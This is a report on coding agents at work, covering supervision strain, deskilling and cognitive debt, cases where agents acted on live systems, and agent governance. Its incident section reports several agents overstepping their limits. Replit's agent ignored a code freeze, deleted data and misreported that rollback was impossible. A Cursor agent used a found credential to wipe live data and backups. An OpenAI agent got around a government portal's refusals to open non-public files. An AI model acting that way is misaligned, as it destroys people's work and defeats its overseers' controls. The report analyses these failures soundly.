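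Half of all respondents reported both a lighter workload and demanding supervision, so the two results come from overlapping groups. Based on the published figures, about 60% of people with a lighter workload found supervision demanding in this sense, compared with roughly three-quarters of the others, a group of only about 35.

The answers are compatible because workload means how much work there is, while demand means how intense it is. The hours in this table are invented to illustrate this.

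| Situation | Hours worked | Demanding hours |
|---|---|---|
| One feature, written by hand | 6 | 3 |
| One feature, written by an agent | 3 | 2.5 |
| Two features, written by agents | 6 | 5 |

In the second row, the developer spends half as long on the feature and slightly less effort, but nearly all of that time is demanding. Typing routine code used to give her a rest between harder decisions. She is better off if she goes home early, but if she fills the day with a second feature, as people tended to do at the company Ranganathan and Ye studied, she works the same hours as before with less rest.

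Wu and colleagues also report that developers who found it more demanding to monitor agents while doing other work were more likely to say that agents had reduced their satisfaction, and that other people's productivity made them doubt their own way of working. These correlations were moderate, at 0.34 and 0.37. About a quarter of respondents said that they enjoyed coding more with agents but were also less satisfied with their work.

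The strain may affect the quality of supervision too. Half of the respondents agreed that they sometimes approved code they did not fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. Those who found monitoring and interruptions more demanding were more likely to agree, but the correlations were weak (0.24 and 0.22). Wu and colleagues leave open whether demanding supervision leads people to accept such code or whether accepting it makes supervision more demanding. The second explanation is plausible because code that nobody fully understands would be tiring to supervise.

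A survey at one software company found milder effects. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues, 2026) analysed answers from 412 employees of JetBrains, where using agents was voluntary. Among technical staff who used coding agents, 31% said that agents increased their cognitive load and 51% said that agents reduced it. Cognitive load had almost no correlation (0.11) with the hours people thought they had saved, so those who reported saving more time did not reliably feel less burdened. One respondent wrote, "I do more, but my brain gets much more tired." JetBrains sells AI coding tools, and its staff may like them more than most people do. Still, the answers suggest that working with agents does not usually cause strain.

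### Hours and errors in the records

Activity logs don't rely on people's memory of their week. The largest set comes from ActivTrak, which sells software that employers use to monitor staff. ActivTrak's *2026 state of the workplace* (2026) compares 10,584 people in the 180 days before and after they started using AI. Time spent on email rose by 104% and on chat and messaging by 145%, and time spent did not fall in any category of work the company measured. ActivTrak called the data "unambiguous" and concluded that AI does not reduce workloads (quoted in Fortune, 2026).

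ActivTrak's data are ambiguous. According to TechIntelPro, ActivTrak also found that the average workday got slightly shorter, from 8 hours 53 minutes to 8 hours 44 minutes, while productive time rose by 5%. A large percentage increase in time spent in an application can start from a few minutes a day, and the workday average may cover different people from the before-and-after comparison. Time in an application is also a poor measure of workload, since an hour of email can be easier than an hour of the work it replaced.

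Futurism's *AI Is Forcing Employees to Work Harder Than Ever* reports that, at the same company, focused, uninterrupted work fell by 9% among AI users and stayed the same among non-users. This comparison is more useful because a change that affected everyone, such as a new meeting policy, would have shown up in both groups. But people who take up AI may also be the ones taking on new projects, and the data cover AI tools in general, so they are limited evidence about agents in particular.

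The evidence for longer working hours in software is weak. At the company He and colleagues studied, off-hours activity rose from 7% to 11% of recorded events and the daily span of activity grew by about 40 minutes, but both figures overstate the change because each additional pull request leaves a timestamp. In public projects, *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (2026) found that 37.2% of commits involving AI fell outside working hours, compared with 35.8% of others, with no consistent difference on weekends. The logs are more consistent with a denser day than a much longer one, which would also explain how someone can feel busier without working later.

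None of these records links a supervisor's fatigue to actual mistakes. The nearest evidence is Anthropic's planted-command test, in which people who had already answered many prompts caught fewer dangerous commands, but habituation rather than fatigue could explain that. A firm could test for a link by planting known faults at different times of day and after different amounts of supervision, then comparing how many its staff catch.

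### Pay and recognition

Entrepreneur reports that workers are managing agents without a raise or a new title. The article relies on Business Insider's interviews and gives no payroll data, so it is unclear how common this is. The chief executive of Daytona, an AI start-up, says its 16 engineers each oversee about five agents on average. People who manage five employees usually have a manager's title and pay, but their work is only partly comparable to the engineers' because agents don't need career advice or cover when they are ill.

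The case for giving people time is stronger. Wu and colleagues recommend that managers count supervision as work and leave enough time for review. Researchers from Microsoft and Imperial College London also want employers to measure the demands of supervising AI and include them in job roles, according to The News International's *AI at work may create new psychological demands for employees, study warns*.

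Some of this work falls on people who didn't start the agent. In the JetBrains survey, 55% of those who answered said they had handled material from colleagues that they suspected was AI-generated, spending an average of 1.6 hours a week on it. Among team leads, the figure was 73%. At a firm that counts pull requests or tokens, an engineer who spends an afternoon repairing a colleague's generated code may get less credit than the colleague does.

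## Do people keep the skill and understanding that supervision needs?

An engineer can repair a colleague's generated code only if she can work out what is wrong with it, and most engineers who can do that today learned by writing code themselves. Agents could make such engineers scarcer, because experts may lose skill when they stop practising and beginners who have always had an agent may never develop it, as Bainbridge predicted for plant operators. A skilled team can also lose track of how its own system works if none of its members wrote or read much of the code. The evidence for these losses varies widely in quality, and much of it concerns tools simpler than agents.

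### Experts who lose practice

The best measurement of experts losing skill comes from medicine. Doctors judge the quality of colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera, partly by the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports on 19 doctors at four Polish centres that introduced detection software in late 2021. The software marks suspected growths on the screen during the examination, so it is much simpler than an agent. The centres then switched it on for some days and off for others, at random.

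Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 27.6 years of experience. In the three months before they began using the software, they found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months afterwards, on days when the software was off, they found adenomas in 22.4% of 648. If the patients were comparable, the doctors were missing adenomas in about six more patients per hundred.

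Only the choice of days was random, however, so other changes could have affected the before-and-after comparison. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), warned against concluding that AI alone caused the drop. The paper itself suggests a heavier workload as another possible cause. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and examinations rose from 795 to 1,382 in a period of similar length. Busier doctors might find fewer adenomas whether or not they have used AI. Even with the software on, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations, below their rate before the software was introduced, though this difference could be due to chance. If the difference is real, either the doctors lost more skill than the software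 made up for, or something else changed too.

A Norwegian trial found no clear loss of skill among doctors who used AI software to detect polyps and then worked without it again. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of the software. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before they had the software and 27.2% after it was removed. For the seven less experienced doctors, the rate was 31.9% before, 39.5% with the software and 36.3% after. Once adjusted for differences between patients, neither group's unaided rate had clearly changed.

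Yuichi Mori worked on both studies, so their different results don't reflect a dispute between opposing research groups. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using the software on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so the loss may disappear once doctors stop using the software. In Poland, the number of advanced adenomas found per examination also hardly changed, so the doctors there may mainly have been missing small growths. The Norwegian trial would not pick up that effect because it didn't count polyps under 5 mm.

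If AI did cause the Polish drop, it probably affected attention more than ability. Three months is a short time for a doctor with decades of experience to forget what an adenoma looks like, and Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors became less focused and less motivated when working without help. A temporary loss of attention is still a problem for a firm that keeps its agents, because an engineer who leaves most changes to agents and writes the urgent ones by hand alternates between working with and without AI, much as the Polish doctors did.

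*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effect on clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill only in the Polish study. A study could test whether programmers lose skill too by asking experienced engineers to find planted bugs before and after several months of working with agents.

### Beginners who never learn

The evidence about beginners is better because researchers can assign them to work with or without AI. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 developers two short tasks using Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. None had used Trio before. Half had a chat assistant, based on GPT-4o, that could see their code and write the whole solution if asked. The other half worked without AI. Everyone had up to 35 minutes and was told to work fast. They then took a quiz without AI.

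In the first pilot, 35% of the comparison group, who were supposed to work without AI, used it anyway. About a quarter still did so in the next pilot, after stricter warnings. The researchers changed recruitment platforms and checked screen recordings before running the main study.

In Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026), the group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without it averaged 67%. The paper reports this as 17% lower, but the difference is in percentage points. Relative to the score of the group without AI, it is about a quarter lower. The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is closer to 15 percentage points. The group with AI finished about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

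The gap was largest on questions about debugging. People without AI ran into more errors and had to solve them, and Shen and Tamkin think this is how they learned. A developer who never gets stuck on Trio would miss that practice in debugging, a skill she would need when an agent's code goes wrong.

Scores varied widely with how people used the assistant.

| How participants used the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
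|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code and pasted that in | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Repeatedly asked it to fix or check code | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |

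The people in the first and last rows all let the assistant write the code. Those in the last row spent a few more minutes asking about it and scored more than twice as high. But there were only two people in that row, and they chose their own method, so they may just have been more curious or more able. Shen and Tamkin do not claim that the method caused the scores.

The trial measured what people remembered minutes after a short task, which may not predict their skill a year later. One point in its favour is that Anthropic, which employs Tamkin and supported Shen through its fellowship programme, sells coding agents and so had no commercial reason to want this result.

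The assistant in this trial was not an agent. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to cause a larger loss, because users no longer have to think through each question before typing it. Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) tested a similar question in *(Im)Paired Programming* by having 54 students build a website with either an agent that edited their code or a chatbot that left them to write the code or adapt general examples. The agent helped students complete the first task, but they understood their code less well and were not prepared to extend it without the agent. Since the comparison group also had AI, the result shows the loss from using an agent beyond any loss from using a chatbot.

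Students who pasted in prompts or automatically accepted edits tended to understand less. Those who used the agent said they understood their code less well, but they still preferred agents because they were quick and easy. Warning beginners that they may understand less may therefore change little, since these students had noticed it themselves.

Outside programming, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a similar pattern in logic puzzles. People asked a simulated assistant for help more often when help was easier to get, and those who asked did worse once the assistant was no longer available. Help is very easy to get from an agent that starts work after one typed sentence.

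Some beginners seem to avoid the loss. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a site for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. Where the records suggested that AI was replacing practice, users' skill generally grew more slowly. This was not true of users on the rosters of two elite competitions. The paper's explanation is that contests without AI select people who use it alongside practice, though unusually talented people may also learn well under almost any conditions.

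In medicine, AI may even help beginners. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors trained with detection software did better on quality measures in their later colonoscopies, although the study had only six doctors. The software gives trainees immediate feedback by pointing out growths in the image they are already looking at, whereas programmers who receive a finished feature from a coding agent get no such feedback unless they stop to study it.

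None of this proves that a generation of programmers is failing to learn. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) gives the same warning and explains why the question is still open. Experiments can measure learning, but only in small groups. Companies' usage records cover huge numbers of people, but they show what people can do with their current skills and tools, not whether they are gaining new skills. For example, if a firm's junior engineers merge as many pull requests as its senior ones, that doesn't show how the juniors would cope if an agent failed.

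### Teams that no longer know their own system

The engineer in the opening example merged three pull requests without reading most of them. Her programming skill hadn't declined by the end of the day, but her firm was now running code that nobody understood. This lack of understanding is cognitive debt. In *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (2026), software researcher Margaret-Anne Storey distinguishes it from intent debt, which is a missing record of what the system is meant to do and why.

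Suppose an agent adds a refund feature to a company's booking software. The request didn't mention a time limit, so the agent had to pick one, and the feature refuses refunds after 48 hours. If nobody on the team knows this rule exists, the team has cognitive debt, which they can remove by reading the code. But unless someone wrote down the reason for the limit, they won't be able to tell whether 48 hours was company policy or the agent's guess.

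Practitioners quoted in *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (2026) describe how both debts build up. One says that models fill in ambiguous requests with assumptions. Another says that the knowledge in a coding session is lost when the session ends. People also don't gain the understanding that writing the code would have given them, and shallower reviews give them less chance to catch up. These are practitioners' opinions about causes and don't show how much understanding a typical team has lost.

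Most measurements are of individuals. A paper by He and colleagues cites *More Code, Less Understanding?* (2026), by Martin-Lopez and colleagues, as evidence that AI assistance weakens developers' understanding and their sense of owning the code. In *Faster but Not Wiser* (2025), participants used GitHub Copilot as an assistant to extend an existing codebase. They completed more of the task with it but did not understand the codebase better. One participant passed all 13 tests but scored 5 out of 13 for comprehension. He said he had copied the first solution Copilot offered, which was correct.

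A firm may need only a correct solution until something breaks. In *Beyond the Commit* (2026), an interview study of developers who use AI coding assistants, interviewees said that knowing their own code deeply helped them fix production problems faster. They connected that knowledge with feeling ownership of the code, which AI seems to weaken. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), students who had used ChatGPT considered 44.6% of their submitted code their own, compared with 80.8% among students without AI.

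*Is This Code Mine?* (2026) describes 33 students who had agents write both the specification and the code. They were divided over whether the code was theirs. One felt that he had built the project but knew he did not "really master the code". Another saw tests keep passing and features apparently progressing while parts of the specification remained unbuilt. A specification should record what a person wants, so if an agent writes it, that person still has to check it against her intent.

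Developers don't need to understand every line equally well. Eleven participants in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) were more comfortable giving a model work that was less critical, less complex or easy to check, and more willing to accept a weaker grasp of that code. Seven asked for smaller pieces of code at a time so they could keep up, and six spent longer studying the result. It is sensible to read less critical code less closely, provided developers can recognise critical code before it fails.

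The main contrary evidence is *Echoes of AI* (2026) by Borg and colleagues. According to He and colleagues, it was a controlled experiment in which developers extended code that others had written with AI assistants, and it found no maintainability penalty. This is evidence against the fear that AI leaves behind code nobody can work on. But the developers were new to the code whether or not AI had helped write it, so the experiment did not test for cognitive debt, which is a team's loss of understanding of its own system. A firm can have maintainable code and still lose hours during an outage because everyone on call is reading it for the first time.

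### The paradox of supervision

Researchers at Anthropic who studied the company's own staff described a "paradox of supervision", in which using agents well requires skills that people may lose by using them. The paradox holds only if expertise makes a real difference when directing an agent and the expertise people lose is the kind they need.

The largest body of evidence for the claim about expertise is Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which analyzes about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A model rated how expert the user seemed at the particular task in each session, so a senior engineer asking her first question about an unfamiliar programming language counted as a beginner. The model also assessed whether the user had achieved the goal and checked for firm evidence of success, such as passing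 tests or committed work.

Novices reached this verified success in 15% of sessions, and people rated intermediate or higher did so in 28–33%. The relative gap was wider in sessions with errors, failed tests or a frustrated user, where experts reached verified success 15% of the time and novices 4%. Novices gave up on 19% of these sessions with no code written, compared with 5–7% for everyone else. These comparisons adjust for the kind and value of the work, the month, the subject and whether the user worked in software.

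Both ratings came from the same transcript, a weakness that these adjustments can't remove. One sign of expertise was whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user, so a person may have looked less expert because their session went badly. Passing tests are also weak evidence of good supervision. The engineer's three pull requests passed their tests, and work with a fault that nobody noticed would count as a success in this analysis.

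Experts also delegate more with each instruction, setting off about 12 actions and 3,200 words of output, compared with about 5 actions and 600 words for novices. People who are better at directing an agent therefore have more to check each time, and the agent's behaviour can be hard to understand. *Code with Me or for Me?* (2026), a study of coding agents by Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues, found that failure to understand the agent's behaviour limited its use.

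Most of the gain in verified success in Anthropic's figures comes between novice and intermediate. If the figures reflect a real effect of expertise, a beginner who never reaches intermediate misses out on at least 13 percentage points, while an expert who slips to intermediate loses about five at most. The beginner's loss is therefore more serious, and it also has better experimental evidence behind it. The developers who let an assistant write their Trio code finished the task but probably remained close to novices at Trio.

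The claim that people are losing the skills they need is easier to dispute, because some skills may no longer be worth keeping. Shen and Tamkin left code-writing questions out of their quiz partly because anyone can look up syntax or ask for it, and they expect remembering it to matter less than designing a system well. In Anthropic's sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time and people in other jobs 29%. The share of sessions spent fixing broken code also fell from 33% to 19% in seven months, although this partly reflects growth in other uses. If people in other jobs can direct an agent almost as well as programmers can, supervision may not suffer much when programmers lose the ability to write code by hand.

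This argument is good for syntax but weaker for debugging. The accountant's success rate doesn't show whether her program has a security hole, and in Yang and colleagues' test, people still caught bugs that the best agent missed. Agents may well learn to catch those bugs too. Until they do, someone has to be able to read the code, and the Trio trial found the largest loss of skill in debugging.

Anthropic gives the example of an accountant who has never used Python but tells Claude exactly which reconciliation rules a script must enforce, then catches the unusual month-end case that the script gets wrong. She can probably do this because she has reconciled many accounts herself. If agents do that work for the people who join after her, those people may have to supervise it without ever having learned the rules by applying them. Skill with the agent will not enable them to recognize that the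 month-end figures are wrong.

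## What has gone wrong when agents acted on live systems?

An agent that can change a live system may delete data before anyone has checked its work, and sometimes nobody finds out for weeks. Five cases between July 2025 and June 2026 have enough public detail to compare, though much of it comes from interested parties, such as a customer who lost data or a company that sells agents.

### Replit, July 2025

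Jason Lemkin, an investor in software companies, spent nine days building an app around a database of business contacts for SaaStr, the community he founded. He used Replit, a platform where people describe the software they want and an agent writes it. The agent could change the live database directly. The test version of the app used that same database, though Lemkin had assumed it used a separate one. SaaStr concedes that this assumption may have been its own fault.

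Lemkin believed that a code freeze was in force, meaning that nothing in the system should change. The freeze was only an instruction, which he had given the agent eleven times in capital letters, and according to SaaStr, Replit had no way to enforce it. The agent kept changing code. After some database queries returned nothing, it ran commands that erased the records of about 1,200 executives and 1,200 companies. Lemkin found the records gone when he returned to the project, according to a Fast Company article quoted on a university blog, *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*. None of the accounts gives the time between the deletion and his return.

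After the deletion, Replit's agent told the user that he could not restore an earlier version, but he recovered the data himself (Fortune, 2025). According to The Stack, Replit's documentation already described a rollback that included the database, though SaaStr says the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation. A user who believed the agent might have abandoned data that still existed. The agent also apologised for destroying "months of work", although the project was nine days old. Its explanation of its own mistake was also generated text, and is poor evidence of why the deletion happened.

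Within 72 hours, Replit's chief executive announced that the platform would separate test databases from live ones automatically, make rollback easier and add a mode for planning without touching the code. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent also reads live data through a read-only copy. SaaStr noted that a planning mode does not enforce a code freeze.

### Amazon's cloud business, December 2025

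In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, had let the company's coding agent, Kiro, change a system that customers use to track their cloud spending. A senior employee said the engineers had left the agent to resolve an issue "without intervention". Employees also said the company treated its AI tools as an extension of whoever ran them, so the agent had the same permissions as the engineer.

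To fix a problem, the AI agent Kiro deleted the environment a system ran in and rebuilt it, causing a 13-hour interruption. Kiro requests authorisation by default before it acts, and an engineer making such a change would normally need a second person's approval. But the engineer had "broader permissions than expected", according to Amazon, and nobody required the second approval.

Amazon has not said how soon its staff noticed the fault. It says the fault affected one service in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer contacted it about the interruption. Afterwards it gave staff more training and made peer review mandatory for access to production systems, which suggests that the second approval had been a custom the system did not enforce.

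Amazon attributes the interruption to "misconfigured access controls—not AI". It also called the newspaper's claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson then told GeekWire that the second event had taken place elsewhere within Amazon, so the company was disputing only where it happened. Amazon and the newspaper agree on most of the facts of the December case, including that the agent was working with permissions that were too broad. They differ mainly over what to call the cause.

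### Amazon's retail site, March 2026

Amazon's shopping site had four high-severity incidents in one week of March 2026. During one of them, shoppers could not check out or see prices for six hours, according to *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026). Amazon says that only one of the incidents it reviewed involved an AI tool, but does not say which one. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki.

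A person made that change, so the case only partly fits this section. Judging by the public accounts, the tool needed access only to the wiki. The limit that failed was in Amazon's own systems, which the company says let one engineer's mistake spread further than it should have. Amazon has said that it fixed the issue and updated its internal guidance, but not how long it took to notice or repair the problem.

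The Financial Times saw two versions of an internal Amazon document about the outages. The first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents going back to the third quarter, but the second left this out. Someone may have removed it because it was embarrassing or because it was wrong. Amazon says none of the incidents involved AI-written code, and outsiders can't tell which version was right without the company's internal reports.

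The reported sign-off rule is equally hard to confirm. Fortune (2026) repeats the newspaper's report that senior engineers would have to approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. Amazon says it introduced no new approval requirements for engineers using AI tools. Yet Roytburg cites internal documents, obtained by CNBC, in which the senior vice president responsible announced "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the site. NDTV, citing Business Insider, describes a 90-day programme covering 335 critical systems, in which engineers must document each change and get two reviews before it goes live.

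These statements can all be true if the new reviews apply to every change on those systems, whether or not an AI tool helped make it. A rule specifically for AI-assisted work has not been confirmed.

### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software for car rental companies. Its founder, Jer Crane, wrote on 25 April that a coding agent had been doing a routine task in the company's test environment, according to 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Crane had reason to think live data was safe, because the task concerned only the test environment and the agent had rules against destructive actions.

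The agent ran into a login problem and used a credential it found in the company's files. PocketOS hadn't realised how much that credential allowed, according to The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database in 9 seconds"*. The agent deleted the storage that held the live database and its recent backups. Crane says the hosting company, Railway, had no confirmation step.

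The deletion took nine seconds, too fast for someone monitoring the agent to notice and step in. The disruption lasted about 30 hours. Particle.news' *Claude-Powered Agent Wipes PocketOS Production Database and Backups* reports that PocketOS had to fall back on a three-month-old backup, so reservations and new customer sign-ups were missing over a weekend. Railway later restored the data from backups it kept elsewhere. It also added a delay before deletions take effect, according to Particle.news' *AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*.

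Crane blamed both the agent and Railway for "systemic failures", a phrase quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds*. The Verge warns that part of his detailed account comes from the agent's own explanation. He also had an obvious interest in emphasizing his suppliers' mistakes more than a powerful credential left in his company's files.

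### An Australian health portal, June 2026

The fifth case happened outside software development, and the organisation affected had not chosen to use an agent. An internal OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicine. The agent could reach the open internet and lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament.

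Researchers use the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, to look up aggregate figures. The government relied on the portal to refuse requests for anything else. When the portal refused some requests from an OpenAI agent, the agent found a way around the refusals and opened non-public files. OpenAI's review found that the agent had obtained aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and found no evidence that it had reached patient records. OpenAI said that "our models took actions we did not intend", but has not explained which limits it had expected to work.

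| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent opens non-public files | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness and take the portal offline | 88 |
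| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |
| 24 September | The government's announcement reaches the public | 97 |

OpenAI discovered that one of its agents had hacked an Australian government health portal while reviewing billions of past runs. It began the review after its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July. The government's own systems had not detected the breach, and an investigation will examine why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

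A search through billions of runs may well take weeks. The 29 days between OpenAI's internal record and its email are harder to excuse, because the portal stayed online with a weakness that OpenAI knew about and the government did not. The email then sat for almost 36 hours in an inbox meant for tips from the public.

No data was lost. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor" and that the minister responsible asked for the statistics to be moved from the ageing portal to a better-protected government site. The government also set up a taskforce to review how it handles incidents involving AI.

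### What the cases have in common

Four weaknesses recur, but no case shows all of them beyond dispute except Replit's.

| Case | Instruction or custom taken for an enforced limit | Access wider than people intended | Test and live systems mixed | Nobody watching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | Yes, the freeze | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon's cloud business | Yes, the second approval | Yes, from the engineer | Not reported | Yes, according to an employee |
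| Amazon's retail site | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | No, an engineer made the change |
| PocketOS | Yes, the rules against destructive actions | Yes, through a credential | Yes | Not reported |
| Medicare portal | Not reported | Yes, by getting around refusals | Partly | Yes |

Lemkin's freeze shows the first weakness most clearly. An instruction is part of the text a model works from, and the model usually follows it but can produce an action that contradicts it. A database that accepts no changes from the agent will block that action whatever the model produces. Repeating the instruction in capitals, even eleven times, may make a lapse less likely but can't rule it out. The person who wrote the instruction can easily feel that she has made the change impossible.

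Firms often give an engineer more access than she needs on a normal day so that she doesn't have to ask each time, and they trust her to use only a little of it. When an agent works under her account, it gets all of that access for a job that may need very little. At PocketOS, nobody had chosen to grant wide access, because the company didn't know what the credential could do.

People reasonably supervise test environments less, because mistakes there aren't supposed to matter. This is safe only if nothing in the test environment can reach live data. In the Medicare case, the agent was probably being tested or trained, since the review that found the case covered OpenAI's evaluation and training runs, but the government portal it reached was live.

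Damage can also build up slowly when nobody is watching. *Amazon's AI agents racked up huge bills while executives try to explain* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Amazon spent $1.8 million on a failed coding project using Claude, and that nobody noticed for nearly five months. No data disappeared, and someone checking the bill regularly could have caught the problem much earlier.

### Would a person have done the same?

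Amazon defended Kiro by saying that the same problem could occur "with any developer tool (AI powered or not) or manual action". Amazon's cloud business, Replit and PocketOS all had access-control failures. In each case, narrower permissions would have prevented the deletion, however badly the agent behaved. The companies seem to have accepted this, because afterwards they mostly changed permissions, reviews and backups. Replit's chief executive, whose company also sells an agent, said that such a deletion "should never be possible".

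But an access-control failure only explains why the damage was possible. To see what the agent contributed, suppose a competent employee had received the same task and access. An employee told eleven times not to change anything would almost certainly have left Lemkin's database alone. One who hit a login problem in PocketOS's test environment might have tried another credential, but would probably have checked what it gave access to before using it to delete anything. A researcher who wanted figures on medical spending would not normally break into a government portal after it refused a request, and if one did, few people would call it a fault in the portal.

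In the retail incident, by contrast, a colleague who had read the same outdated wiki page could have given the same bad advice, and the engineer might have trusted it just as much. Amazon's denial that AI caused the outage is therefore quite plausible, if its account of the facts is complete.

The December outage is the hardest to judge because engineers sometimes delete and rebuild systems, and Amazon has published too little about the original fault to show whether doing so here was a reckless choice or an ordinary one that went badly. But if the newspaper's sources are right, an engineer doing the work by hand would normally have needed a colleague's approval. Amazon can't fully equate the agent's action with a manual one if that check did not apply to the agent.

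Loose permissions had often worked well enough because the people who held them were cautious and could ask a colleague when unsure. An agent given the same permissions may not reliably show that caution, and it may finish before anyone can object. Blame has legal consequences, but preventing another deletion requires looking at both the agent and the permissions. A firm that blames only the agent may leave the permissions unchanged, and one that blames only the permissions may keep assuming that an agent will use them as its engineers did. Enforced limits are the more dependable remedy.

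### Why a list of incidents gives no failure rate

Public lists of incidents are not enough to calculate a failure rate, because they give a poor count of failures and no count of the times a failure could have occurred.

People hear about an incident when someone has a reason to publicise it. Lemkin posted his experience as it unfolded, and Crane's post drew more than 6.8 million views. The outage at Amazon's cloud business prompted no customer enquiries and became public because employees talked to a newspaper. A review prompted by a different incident uncovered the Medicare breach. If a small firm restores a deleted table from last night's backup and tells no one, the incident will probably never appear on any list.

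Incident lists also repeat the mistakes of early reports. OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an incident monitor entry whose summary is labelled as AI-generated, refers to "permanent data loss", although Lemkin got his data back. AI Incident Database's *PocketOS Production Database Was Reportedly Deleted by Cursor AI Agent* (2026) reproduces a press article. The Standard dated both outages in the Financial Times story to December, but the Financial Times had dated only one of them to that month. Someone counting incidents by month from such reports would get the wrong total.

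The missing denominator, the total number of agent sessions on live systems, matters even more. Suppose a perfect list contained 50 deletions of live data in a year. That would be one deletion in 200,000 sessions if there had been 10 million sessions, but one in 20 million if there had been a billion. A growing list also doesn't show that agents are getting worse. If their use doubles while the failure rate falls by a quarter, the number of incidents still rises by half.

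Comparing agents with people would require the same figures for changes people make by hand, on systems of similar importance and with similar permissions. Amazon told the Financial Times that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. Its engineers work both with and without these tools, and it closely tracks who uses them, so it is well placed to check. But its public statements on the outages include no such figures.

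## Who is responsible for an agent's work, under company rules and the law?

Before a firm can make someone responsible for its agents, it has to know which agents it has. PocketOS learned how much access one of its credentials gave only after an agent had used it to delete the company's database. Raj Sharma, a managing partner at the consultancy EY, which advises companies on AI, writes in *The AI risk that few organizations are governing* (2026) that most large companies can say how many people have access to their financial systems, but few can say how many agents do. He gives no figures. Deloitte's *State of AI in the Enterprise* (2026) describes an AI leader who discovered that there was no clear list of the AI tools and models in use, because teams had developed them without central tracking.

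### Why company controls lag behind

Most company controls run on a schedule. Typically, a board meets every few weeks to approve new software, managers check every few months who has access to which systems, and auditors come once a year. This suits employees, who have named accounts and usually stay for years, and software that does the same thing until somebody installs a new version. But as Sharma points out, an agent may act on a user's behalf across several systems without a stable identity of its own. Employees also set up agents within their own departments, and often nobody keeps track of an agent from when it is created to when it is shut down.

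Suppose a firm reviews access every 90 days and its agents each run for two weeks. If people start agents evenly through the quarter, only about 16% will be running on the day of a review, and the reviewers will miss the rest. By comparison, an employee who stays for three years will come up in 12 reviews.

An agent can change after an approval board approves it. A small firm that approved Claude Code in June 2026, for example, might not have reviewed it again before automated approval became the default in August.

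A board that meets once a month is fast enough to set rules that can stand for years, such as a ban on agents deleting live data. It is much less suited to overseeing lists of agents and their permissions, which can be out of date within days.

### What the "one firm in five" figure means

Deloitte surveyed 3,235 senior leaders in 24 countries in August and September 2025, half from IT and half from other parts of the business. It reports that 21% of companies had "a mature model for governance of autonomous agents". In a later summary, Deloitte wrote that the other roughly 80% lacked mature capabilities such as clear limits on what agents may decide alone, real-time monitoring and full records of agents' actions.

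The report includes the survey question for most of its charts but not for this figure, so it's unclear whether respondents saw a definition of "mature". One director may have taken it to mean having a written policy, while another may have taken it to mean having a system that can stop an agent.

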